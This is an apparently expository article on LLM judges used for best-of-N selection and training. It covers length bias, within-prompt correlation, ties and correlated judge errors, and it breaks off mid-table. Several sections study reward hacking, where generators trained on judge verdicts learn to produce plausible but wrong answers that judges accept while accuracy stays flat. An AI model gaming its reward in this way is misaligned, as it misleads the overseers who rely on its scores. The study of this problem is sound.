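Xu and colleagues tested the consequences on answers of known quality. Each pool held 30 answers to factual questions. Every answer had the same number of statements, true or false, and exactly five answers contained only true ones. Some answers also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content, and these were assigned independently of quality. Fifteen LLM judges compared every pair in both orders. A standard model then used the verdicts to rank the answers, with and without a correction for elaboration.

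| Judge | Pools | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 93% | 87% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1–3 each | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 12% | 8% |

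*Share of the five best answers that each ranking placed in its top five, from Xu and colleagues.*

With more comparisons, the uncorrected ranking for the first five judges converged on the wrong top five, because each answer's estimate settles at q + c × x. An elaborate answer then stays ranked above a better terse one whenever the difference in quality is smaller than the credit for elaboration.

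The correction worked well partly because the test satisfied its assumption. But on SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores where longer summaries tended to be better, correcting for length lowered the share of top summaries found, from 52% to 43%. In the main results, only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for a statistically significant improvement, and the perfect results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from one pool each.

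### Length bias in the judges of 2026

The size and even the direction of a measured length bias depend on what makes the answer longer. In Xu and colleagues' preliminary tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version in every pair with equal content, but it penalised obvious filler. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on ordinary chat answers and found almost no length bias in any of them, with the largest value, 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The paper cautions that this result comes from one set of instructions and one definition of length bias.

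*Judging the Judges* also paired complete answers with versions that stop too early, to test whether judges favour completeness or just length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had preferred padded answers, chose the complete answer every time. Claude Sonnet 4, which had preferred unpadded answers, chose the complete one 96% of the time. A judge can therefore reliably prefer complete answers to incomplete ones and still overrate padding.

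Reward models' old preference for length has weakened and sometimes reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a verbose version averaging 477. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer to the wrong one more often when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did so more often when it was concise. These models sometimes scored a verbose correct answer below a shorter wrong one, which goes beyond a reasonable penalty for needless words.

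In pools of 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Its square is 0.01, so length would be associated with about 1% of the score gain, compared with 30% to 52% for Singhal and colleagues' reward models. The difference is large, even though the prompts and generators were different and a linear correlation misses a preference for medium length.

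Length corrections can overshoot when developers check them across prompts, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Some prompts need long answers and also tend to receive high rewards, so length and reward are correlated across prompts. Subtracting the overall trend from every score can therefore favour short answers within each prompt.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a published length correction on AlpacaEval prompts. The correction reduced the average overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. Within prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

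Lamparth and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a reward that subtracted points for every token. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They attribute this to the length penalty discouraging expressions of doubt, which reward models already tend to score lower. Shorter answers may also leave out content that helps the model answer correctly, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

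They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection, or from one that moves the bias to another feature. This holds even if the true quality of every test answer is known, because the outcome also depends on which answers the generator writes. A developer therefore has to run best-of-N or train the generator briefly with the corrected judge, then measure the quality, length and confidence of the resulting answers.

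## A chat judge that agrees with the reference overall but chooses poorly within a prompt

Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, but developers usually check a judge on answers to many prompts. A judge can do well on this check by scoring answers higher when their prompts tend to get good answers. That doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures how much a judge's performance on these two tasks can differ.

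Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. Two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. According to the paper, GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Each answer also had a stored reference label between 0 and 1, which Landesberg treated as its true quality. For each prompt, Landesberg selected the answer with the highest judge score, breaking ties at random.

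The correlation between judge scores and reference labels was 0.47 across all 20,000 answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge picked the answer with the highest label for 32% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random picking. Recovery, the fraction of a perfect judge's quality gain that the real judge achieved, was 21% (95% interval 19% to 23%).

In the normal model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation and the genuine share is its square, which would give a recovery of 27% and a genuine share of about 7%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall in recovery mostly to tied scores. Using the overall correlation by mistake would put the genuine share at 22%.

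### Prompt averages and candidate deviations

Each judge score is the average score for the prompt plus the candidate's deviation from that average, and reference labels can be split the same way. If someone asks for the capital of France, all four answers probably get high marks from both the judge and the reference, while all four attempts at a proof beyond the generator's ability probably get low marks from both. These differences between prompts make the judge's scores correlate with the reference labels even if the judge cannot tell the four answers to a prompt apart.

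In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance in reference labels. Deviations average zero within each prompt, so the covariances of the two parts add up, and the overall correlation is

r = √(b_S b_R) × r_between + √(w_S w_R) × r_within

Here b_S and w_S are the fractions of the judge's variance between and within prompts, and b_R and w_R are the same fractions for the reference. r_between is the correlation between the judge's and the reference's prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation between their deviations from those averages.

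Landesberg's figures give r_between a weight of 0.77 and r_within a weight of 0.22. Within-prompt agreement, which selection depends on, therefore contributes only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. That correlation would still have been 0.41 if the judge had been useless within every prompt, and only 0.63 if it had been perfect within every prompt.

A judge can choose badly among answers to the same question even when its overall correlation with the reference is high. In a small example, three questions have three answers each, and the judge's average score for each question equals the reference average.

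| Question | Reference scores for A, B, C | Judge's scores for A, B, C | Selected answer | Its reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 8, 7 | A | 9 |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 6, 5 | B | 5 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | C | 1 |

*An invented example in which the overall correlation is 0.90 and the within-prompt correlation is zero.*

The judge picks the best answer once, the middle one once and the worst one once. A perfect judge's selections would average 6, but this judge's average 5, the same as all nine answers, so recovery is zero.

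Recalibrating a judge can improve its overall correlation with the reference without improving its choices. Landesberg tried this on five other judges by fitting a curve that mapped judge scores to reference labels without reversing the order of any two scores. The overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Such a curve cannot change which candidate scores highest, except by creating or breaking ties.

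Easy comparisons also inflate an audit's scores. The data included a fifth answer to each prompt, written by a model told to be unhelpful. Adding these answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

### Why most pairs were tied

The judge used only about 20 different scores. It gave the same score to both answers in 67% of same-prompt pairs, compared with 16% for the reference labels. In 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so selection mostly meant discarding the weaker answers and choosing among the rest at random. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge scores all four equally, choosing among them at random gives an average quality of 0.74, well below the best answer's 0.90.

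A 20-level scale does little harm by itself. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 58% to 55%, and even five levels left it at 41%. The problem arises when most answers get the same few scores. In a public sample of similar data that Sood (2026) examined in *From Scores to Signs*, the judge, GPT-4.1-nano, gave exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 to 61% of the 480 answers with reference labels.

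Ties were also most common between similar answers, the kind best-of-N usually has to choose from. In Sood's sample, GPT-4.1-nano tied on 12 of 14 pairs from the same model with the same instructions, but on only 2 of 20 pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful.

Averaging repeated scorings breaks many ties but may add little information. When Landesberg averaged five scorings per answer on 500 prompts, the fraction of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48% to 51%.

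### Comparing two answers directly

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when it sees them side by side. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs and instructed the judge to declare a tie only if the answers were indistinguishable.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 60% | 4% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties excluded | 75% | 81% |
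| Recovery | 21% | 61% |

*Best-of-2 results from Landesberg's study.*

The improvement came largely from 3,662 pairs whose separate scores were tied but whose reference labels differed. Direct comparison produced a winner in 98% of these pairs and was correct about 79% of the time. Accuracy rose from 66% for pairs with close labels to 94% for pairs with labels far apart.

However, 500 of the 7,000 pairs compare an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. These control pairs are easy, and they count heavily towards recovery because their answers differ greatly in quality. Landesberg notes that they inflate the overall recovery figures, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than either figure alone. Best-of-2 is also an easier task than best-of-4.

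The results for best-of-4 conflict. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available direct comparisons raised recovery from 21% to 51%, but almost none of those prompts had verdicts on all six possible pairs. When Landesberg collected all six, direct comparison recovered less than separate scoring, with 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 69% against 80% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Direct comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but they are the only ones that test a complete best-of-4 procedure.

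When GPT-5 scored answers separately, it recovered 21% of the possible gain in the main study and 80% in the 40-prompt test, and these figures are hard to reconcile. The scores in the main study may have come from a weaker model. The study's data closely match those of *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used the same five kinds of answer to about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge there was GPT-4.1-nano, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* also reports that GPT-5 could not run at temperature zero, the setting the later paper gives for its judge.

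If the later study reused GPT-4.1-nano's scores, much of the rise from 21% to 61% would come from using a stronger judge, and direct comparison would have helped less than it appears. This is conjecture, since the later paper names GPT-5 as the judge for both methods. The reference labels probably record GPT-5's opinions, so any bias that a judge shares with GPT-5 would count as quality, as in the experiments with a gold model.

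*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier findings that direct comparison agrees better with people than separate scoring does, but is more biased towards verbosity and tone. Its verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that no answer is clearly the best.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), when a generator added irrelevant features that the judge favoured, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners in direct comparisons even though the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, respectively. On many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. A lower tie rate is therefore an improvement only if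 recovery also rises, because noise or a bias feature can break ties as well as quality.

### Other judges and other candidates

Landesberg repeated the separate scoring with five more judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
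| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

*Best-of-4 results from Landesberg's study.*

Every judge had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, and its recovery was within six percentage points of its within-prompt correlation. The normal model therefore seems a fair approximation even with many ties. GPT-5.2 did far better than the rest, though part of its lead may come from sharing GPT-5's preferences, if GPT-5 produced the labels.

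A test on mathematics avoids that problem, because the reference is whether the answer is correct. On 512 problems, 70% of the variance in correctness was within prompts, so prompt averages had less influence on the overall correlation. The overall correlation was 0.38, the correlation within prompts was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. So an overall correlation is less misleading when answers to the same prompt differ a lot, but it still doesn't measure how well the judge selects.

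The main study does not test the most common use of best-of-N, in which one generator writes all the candidates. Only one of the six pairs among its four answers came from the same model with the same instructions. The judge may therefore have responded partly to differences between systems, such as the larger model's style, that would not exist among candidates from a single generator.

Landesberg ran a small pilot of the common case, with four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was only 2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could easily be much higher or lower. Still, the pilot is a reason not to assume that results for answers from different systems also hold for answers from a single model.

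A judge that chooses poorly between answers to the same prompt can still rank whole systems well. Landesberg and Narayan ranked their five systems by their average uncorrected score from GPT-4.1-nano, and put 91% of pairs in the right order across samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts. But averaging did not remove the bias. Even after they calibrated the scores on ordinary answers, the judge overrated the deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

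### What to report before using a judge for selection

An audit should use the same generator, the same kind of prompts and the same pool size as the system in use, without adding obviously bad candidates. The most important figure is recovery, because it measures what selection achieves. Measuring it requires reference labels for every candidate in a pool, preferably from people or an objective test rather than a model related to the judge. The audit should also report how often the judge picks the best candidate. If several candidates are nearly as good as the best, this rate can be low even when recovery is high.

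Within-prompt correlation and tie rates help explain low recovery. If the correlation is reasonable but the top scores are often tied, a different scoring format may help. If ties are rare and the correlation is low, the judge is ranking the candidates badly. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, but this is a rule of thumb from one data set. For larger pools, the audit also needs to check the quality of the highest-scoring candidates separately.

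Labels for a few hundred prompts can give a useful estimate of recovery. Using about 500 randomly chosen prompts, Landesberg estimated it at 23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%. That is precise enough to distinguish the main study's judge from one that recovers half of the possible gain.

None of these figures identifies a bias. A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 could result from noise, rounding or a preference for confident answers, and Landesberg did not determine which features distinguished the winning answers. The study found no systematic effect of length on the judge's errors, but it did not examine tone or formatting in the same way. An audit therefore also needs to record how the judge's errors vary with each suspected feature among answers to the same prompt, and whether the errors persist when the judge scores those answers again. It should give the reported gain next to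 the quality gain, in the same units, because recovery alone does not show how much of the reported gain is genuine.

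## Code and mathematics: selecting wrong answers that look right

The genuine share is easier to measure in code and mathematics than in chat. A program passes or fails its tests, and a judge accepts or rejects it, so true quality and the judge's score are on the same scale. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compares the two for judges that see an answer but no reference solution. The paper is a single-author preprint about models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is better evidence about how such judges fail than about how often the strongest ones do.

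### Sixteen programs per problem

Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The same model then judged each program using only the problem statement and the code. Because the judge could only accept or reject a program, best-of-N meant picking at random among the accepted ones. Hidden unit tests provided the held-out measure of correctness.

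| | One program | Selected from 16 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 47% | 88% | 41 points |
| Program passes hidden tests | 27% | 29% | 2 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 59 points | 39 points |

*Results from Zhou. The approval rates are the reported success rates plus the reported gaps.*

Approval rose by about 0.41 and success by about 0.02, so the genuine share was 0.02 / 0.41, or 5%. Of the 120 selected programs, the judge approved about 105 and about 35 worked. The 5% is imprecise because a rise of 0.02 is only two or three problems, and the true share could be zero or a few times larger. The gap between approval and success among the selected programs is much more certain, with a 95% interval from 51 to 67 points.

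Approval climbs quickly because a larger pool gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a problem is so hard that all sixteen of the generator's programs are wrong, and the judge accepts one wrong program in ten. The judge then accepts at least one of the sixteen 81% of the time, and best-of-N returns it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) concludes more generally that if a judge ever accepts wrong answers, more samples cannot raise accuracy above a certain limit.

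Success hardly rose, probably because the problems differ greatly in difficulty. In an audit of single programs from the same model, the judge accepted 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. If all problems were equally hard, choosing among accepted programs would have raised success from 30% to 46%. But as in Landesberg's chat data, much of the judge's apparent skill may come from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Even a perfect judge could not help on problems where all sixteen programs fail.

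Zhou found a similar gap on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each of the 30 problems and judged them itself. With 16 candidates, the gap was 35 points. The data are messy, since the token limit cut off 21% of the answers and 32% had no readable final answer. Among the 300 answers without these defects, the gap for a single answer was 14 points.

Other judges then scored the same 1,920 programs, under a strict instruction and a more lenient one.

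| Judge | Gap with strict instruction | Gap with lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | not tested |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11 | 72 |

*Gap in percentage points between approval and success for the program selected from 16, from Zhou.*

A negative gap means that the judge rejected working programs more often than it approved broken ones, which can happen even when the judge chooses badly. In the audit of single programs, Llama accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under the strict instruction, and 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones under the lenient one. It could barely tell correct programs from wrong ones under either instruction. Changing the instruction mostly changed how readily Llama approved any program, much as a severe marker lowers every grade by a constant amount.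 The gap after selection is therefore a poor measure of a judge's ability unless one also knows how much selection raised the success rate.

### Two kinds of error and a ceiling

A judge that accepts or rejects can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the fraction of correct answers that it rejects. If a fraction a of the answers is correct, the judge approves

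approval = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

The first term counts correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts wrong ones. Subtracting the accuracy a gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)FPR − a·FNR

In the audit of single programs, the share of correct programs, a, was 0.30, the FPR was 0.445 and the FNR was 0.12, which gives a gap of 0.3115 − 0.036, or about 0.275. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects no correct one, so it cannot exceed 1 − a. For the programs selected from 16, this ceiling was 71 points and the gap was 59, so the judge must have approved at least 83% of the broken programs selected.

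The ceiling explains why weak generators are the most exposed: they make more errors for the judge to accept. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. For a generator that is right 70% of the time, the gap on a single answer is −1 point. For one that is right 10% of the time, it is 17 points. Selection widens the difference. In a very large pool, almost every problem has an accepted answer, and the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer is correct is

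a(1 − FNR) / (a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR)

If every problem is equally hard, this comes to 91% for the stronger generator and 33% for the weaker one. The judge approves nearly all selected answers in both cases, so the gaps are 9 and 67 points.

This calculation holds the judge's error rates fixed, but in practice they depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's work and found that weak generators' errors are easier to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas strong ones tend to reason consistently from an early mistake. At those rates, the gap would be at most 19 points for a weak generator that is right 40% of the time and at most 17 for a strong one that is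 right 80% of the time. A stronger generator therefore has a smaller maximum gap but may come closer to it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that developers should measure a judge's false-positive rate on the generator's own errors, since a judge can do very well on other errors and still miss these.

### Training a model to please its own judge

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, whereas Zhou's main experiment trained a model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgements of its answers. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions from GSM8K and judged them without a reference solution. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the cycle ran twice.

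On 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The model gave about as many wrong answers as before, but the judge accepted 91% of them instead of 65%. The wrong answers it accepted were cleanly laid out but had faulty arithmetic. They were also shorter than before, so padding does not explain the rise in approval.

Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics to 21% by requiring a fixed output format and switching off its usual reasoning. This left far more errors for the judge to accept. When the model could reason normally, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was much smaller.

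| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics with reasoning | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89% | 11 | −4 |

*Gaps in percentage points, from Zhou.*

The inflation also does not happen every time. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five training runs while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two runs, neither changed significantly.

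In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method and the data but rewarded answers that matched the known solution instead of answers the judge approved. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value. Rewarding the judge's verdicts had raised approval by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

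Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found much the same with a different training method and separate, fixed judges. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges' approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new questions never rose by more than 4 points. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while approval reached 100%. In one accepted answer, the model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

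Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by 5 points, so the judge caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller model did not measurably improve even with that reward, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judges. Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer of the trained models' errors, but judges of similar size from different families also differed widely. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training closed 37% of the gap between the initial share of wrong answers accepted and 100% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

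Neither study shows a benefit from judge rewards, but a stronger model can gain from them for a while. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy rose from a little under 67% to a peak of 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. Training that rewarded correct answers directly reached 77%. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models, whereas Zhou's model started with a judge that already accepted most of its errors.

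### Errors that several judges share

A natural defence is to use a different judge. After the self-play training, Zhou gave Qwen3-4B's answers to judges that had not been used in it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
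| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

*Results of one training run, from Zhou. Over three runs, the share that all three judges accepted rose from 44% to 65% on average.*

The model had trained only on its own verdicts, but every other judge also accepted more of its errors, so it had learned more than how to exploit a quirk of one judge.

Requiring all three judges to accept an answer is the strictest way to combine them, but this rule still accepted 55% of the wrong answers and only 64% of the correct ones, so it barely separated the two. The main reason is that each judge on its own accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Even if their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 0.91 × 0.92 × 0.57, or 47%, of the wrong answers. The overlap between their errors accounts for the rest. Llama did nearly all of the rejecting, since the other two judges together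 rejected fewer than 20 of the about 600 wrong answers it accepted.

The overlap between the judges' errors mattered more for code. Three judges accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong programs from Qwen3-1.7B. If their errors had been independent, 7% of these programs would have been accepted by all three, but all three accepted 16%.

Zhou attributes the overlap to how plausible an answer looks, which raises every judge's chance of accepting it. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 60% of wrong answers, and if their decisions were independent, all three would accept 22%. But all three accept 73% of the plausible answers and 3% of the others, an average of 38%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, all three accept 73% of wrong answers. Using a majority vote instead of requiring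 unanimity would not help, because more plausible answers pass at least as often under any rule where an extra approval never counts against an answer.

Training against the panel itself did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

Overlapping errors are also common among other models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were worth little more than two independent ones. Models often reach the same wrong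 answer, which is one source of the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the answer correct. This inflates the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own family.

But errors do not always transfer between judges. When Wang showed Llama-3.2-3B the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B had accepted, it was hardly more likely than before to accept them, and those that the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 had accepted transferred only in part. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that a judge from another family usually helps more than a model judging itself, because models favour reasoning that resembles their own. In Zhou's table, Llama was also a stricter judge than Qwen3-4B, though still far too lenient.

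### Judges that commit to an answer first

Telling the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve the problem itself and to reject when in doubt helped little, since it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own final answer before comparing, and accepted a candidate only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate throughout. Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished gave the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

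A judge that commits first can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently. If it solves a fraction s of the problems where the candidate is wrong, then

FPR ≤ 1 − s

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7%. A rate of 72% means that either the candidate influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution or the judge did not solve the problem as instructed. When Zhou used the hidden-candidate version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but accuracy still did not rise much.

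The comparison is not entirely fair to ordinary judging. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while in the Gemma runs the solver had 2,048 tokens and could reason freely, so extra computation may explain part of the improvement. The setting also favours the method. The candidates were right about 20% of the time because they came from a model that was not allowed to reason, while the judge solved 93% of the same problems, so a user with such a judge would do better to use its answer directly.

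Having the judge commit to its own answer first stops working when it cannot solve the problem. On the LiveCodeBench programs, the judge had to sketch its own algorithm before giving a verdict. With 16 candidates, the gap fell from 38 points to 23 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 59 to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, probably because correct programs can look quite different, so the judge cannot simply check that they match. A smaller gap may also partly reflect a stricter judge, as it did with Llama.

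Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this dependence on solving ability into a formula. They assume that any judge without a reference solution works out an answer, which is correct with probability c, and accepts a candidate only if it agrees. If a question has k possible answers and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts a correct candidate with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it rates a correct candidate above a wrong one, with ties counting half, is therefore

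1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

This exceeds one half only if c is greater than 1/k, so the judge must solve the problems more often than it would by guessing. If the judge and the generator tend to make the same mistakes, the true figure is lower. On research mathematics with five options, Claude Sonnet solved 27% of the questions. The formula's limit was 54%, and the measured figure was 49%, no better than chance. On factual questions it solved 57%, and the measured figure was 74% against a limit of 78%. The formula does not cover judges that can check an answer without solving the problem, for instance by substituting it into an equation.

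### Stronger judges and running the code

Judges in 2026 are much better than the ones Zhou tested, but they still make mistakes when they only read a program. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 900 programs that people and language models had written for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Two thirds of the programs were wrong, so a judge that rejected every program would be right 67% of the time. On the harder problems, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct verdict for 82% of the programs without running any code.

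A judge that can run a program has evidence beyond how the code looks. Deng and colleagues let Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write and run its own tests, then trained it mainly to find inputs that make a faulty program fail. Its accuracy on the harder problems rose from 65%, slightly worse than rejecting everything, to 85%, and it found a valid failing input for 79% of the wrong programs. Such an input proves that a program is wrong, however convincing the code looks, but the judge can still accept wrong programs whose faults its tests miss.

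## Repeated rounds of rewriting against the same judge

The best-of-N procedure described so far selects once. Many systems then generate variants of the winner, score them with the same judge, keep the best one and repeat. Developers use such loops to revise essays, improve the instructions they give a model, and evolve programs. Unlike self-play training, these loops leave the generator as it is and change only the text it starts from.

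### Five rounds of best-of-4

Suppose the winner of each round passes on its features in full, so that a padded answer produces padded variants. Each variant then has its parent's quality and bias plus new differences, which are independent and normal with average zero and spreads σ_Q and σ_B. What the variants inherit adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect the choice between them. Each round is an ordinary best-of-K selection on the new differences, and the gains add up. After T rounds with K variants each,

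quality gain = T × e_K × σ_Q² / σ_S

bias gain = T × e_K × σ_B² / σ_S

| Procedure | Judge calls | Quality gain | Bias gain | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of best-of-4 | 4 | 0.46 | 1.84 | 20% |
| One round of best-of-20 | 20 | 0.84 | 3.34 | 20% |
| Five rounds of best-of-4 | 20 | 2.30 | 9.21 | 20% |

*Expected gains over the starting text for the judge with σ_Q = 1 and σ_B = 2.*

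The genuine share of the gain does not depend on the number of rounds, just as it did not depend on the number of candidates. But with the same 20 judge calls, five rounds move the text almost three times as far as one round. A single pool would need more than four million candidates to move it that far, because e_N grows so slowly, whereas each round adds a full step to the last winner.

The distance matters because the model assumes that padding does no harm. If the quality spread is one point and the judge gives half a point for every hundred superfluous words, the best of 20 answers has about 670 superfluous words and the answer after five rounds has about 1,840. A reader may tolerate 670, but an answer with 1,840 is probably worse than a short answer of lower quality. Repeated rewriting can therefore push answers out of the range where quality and the bias feature are independent long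 before a single selection would.

### When improvements run out

The model also assumes that the fifth round offers as much room for improvement as the first. In practice, an early rewrite may fix an error that later rewrites can't fix again, but any round can add another confident phrase. One way to model this is to halve the variance of quality each round and keep the variance of bias the same.

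| Round | Variance of quality | Quality gain | Bias gain | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.84 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.00 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 2.03 | 3% |
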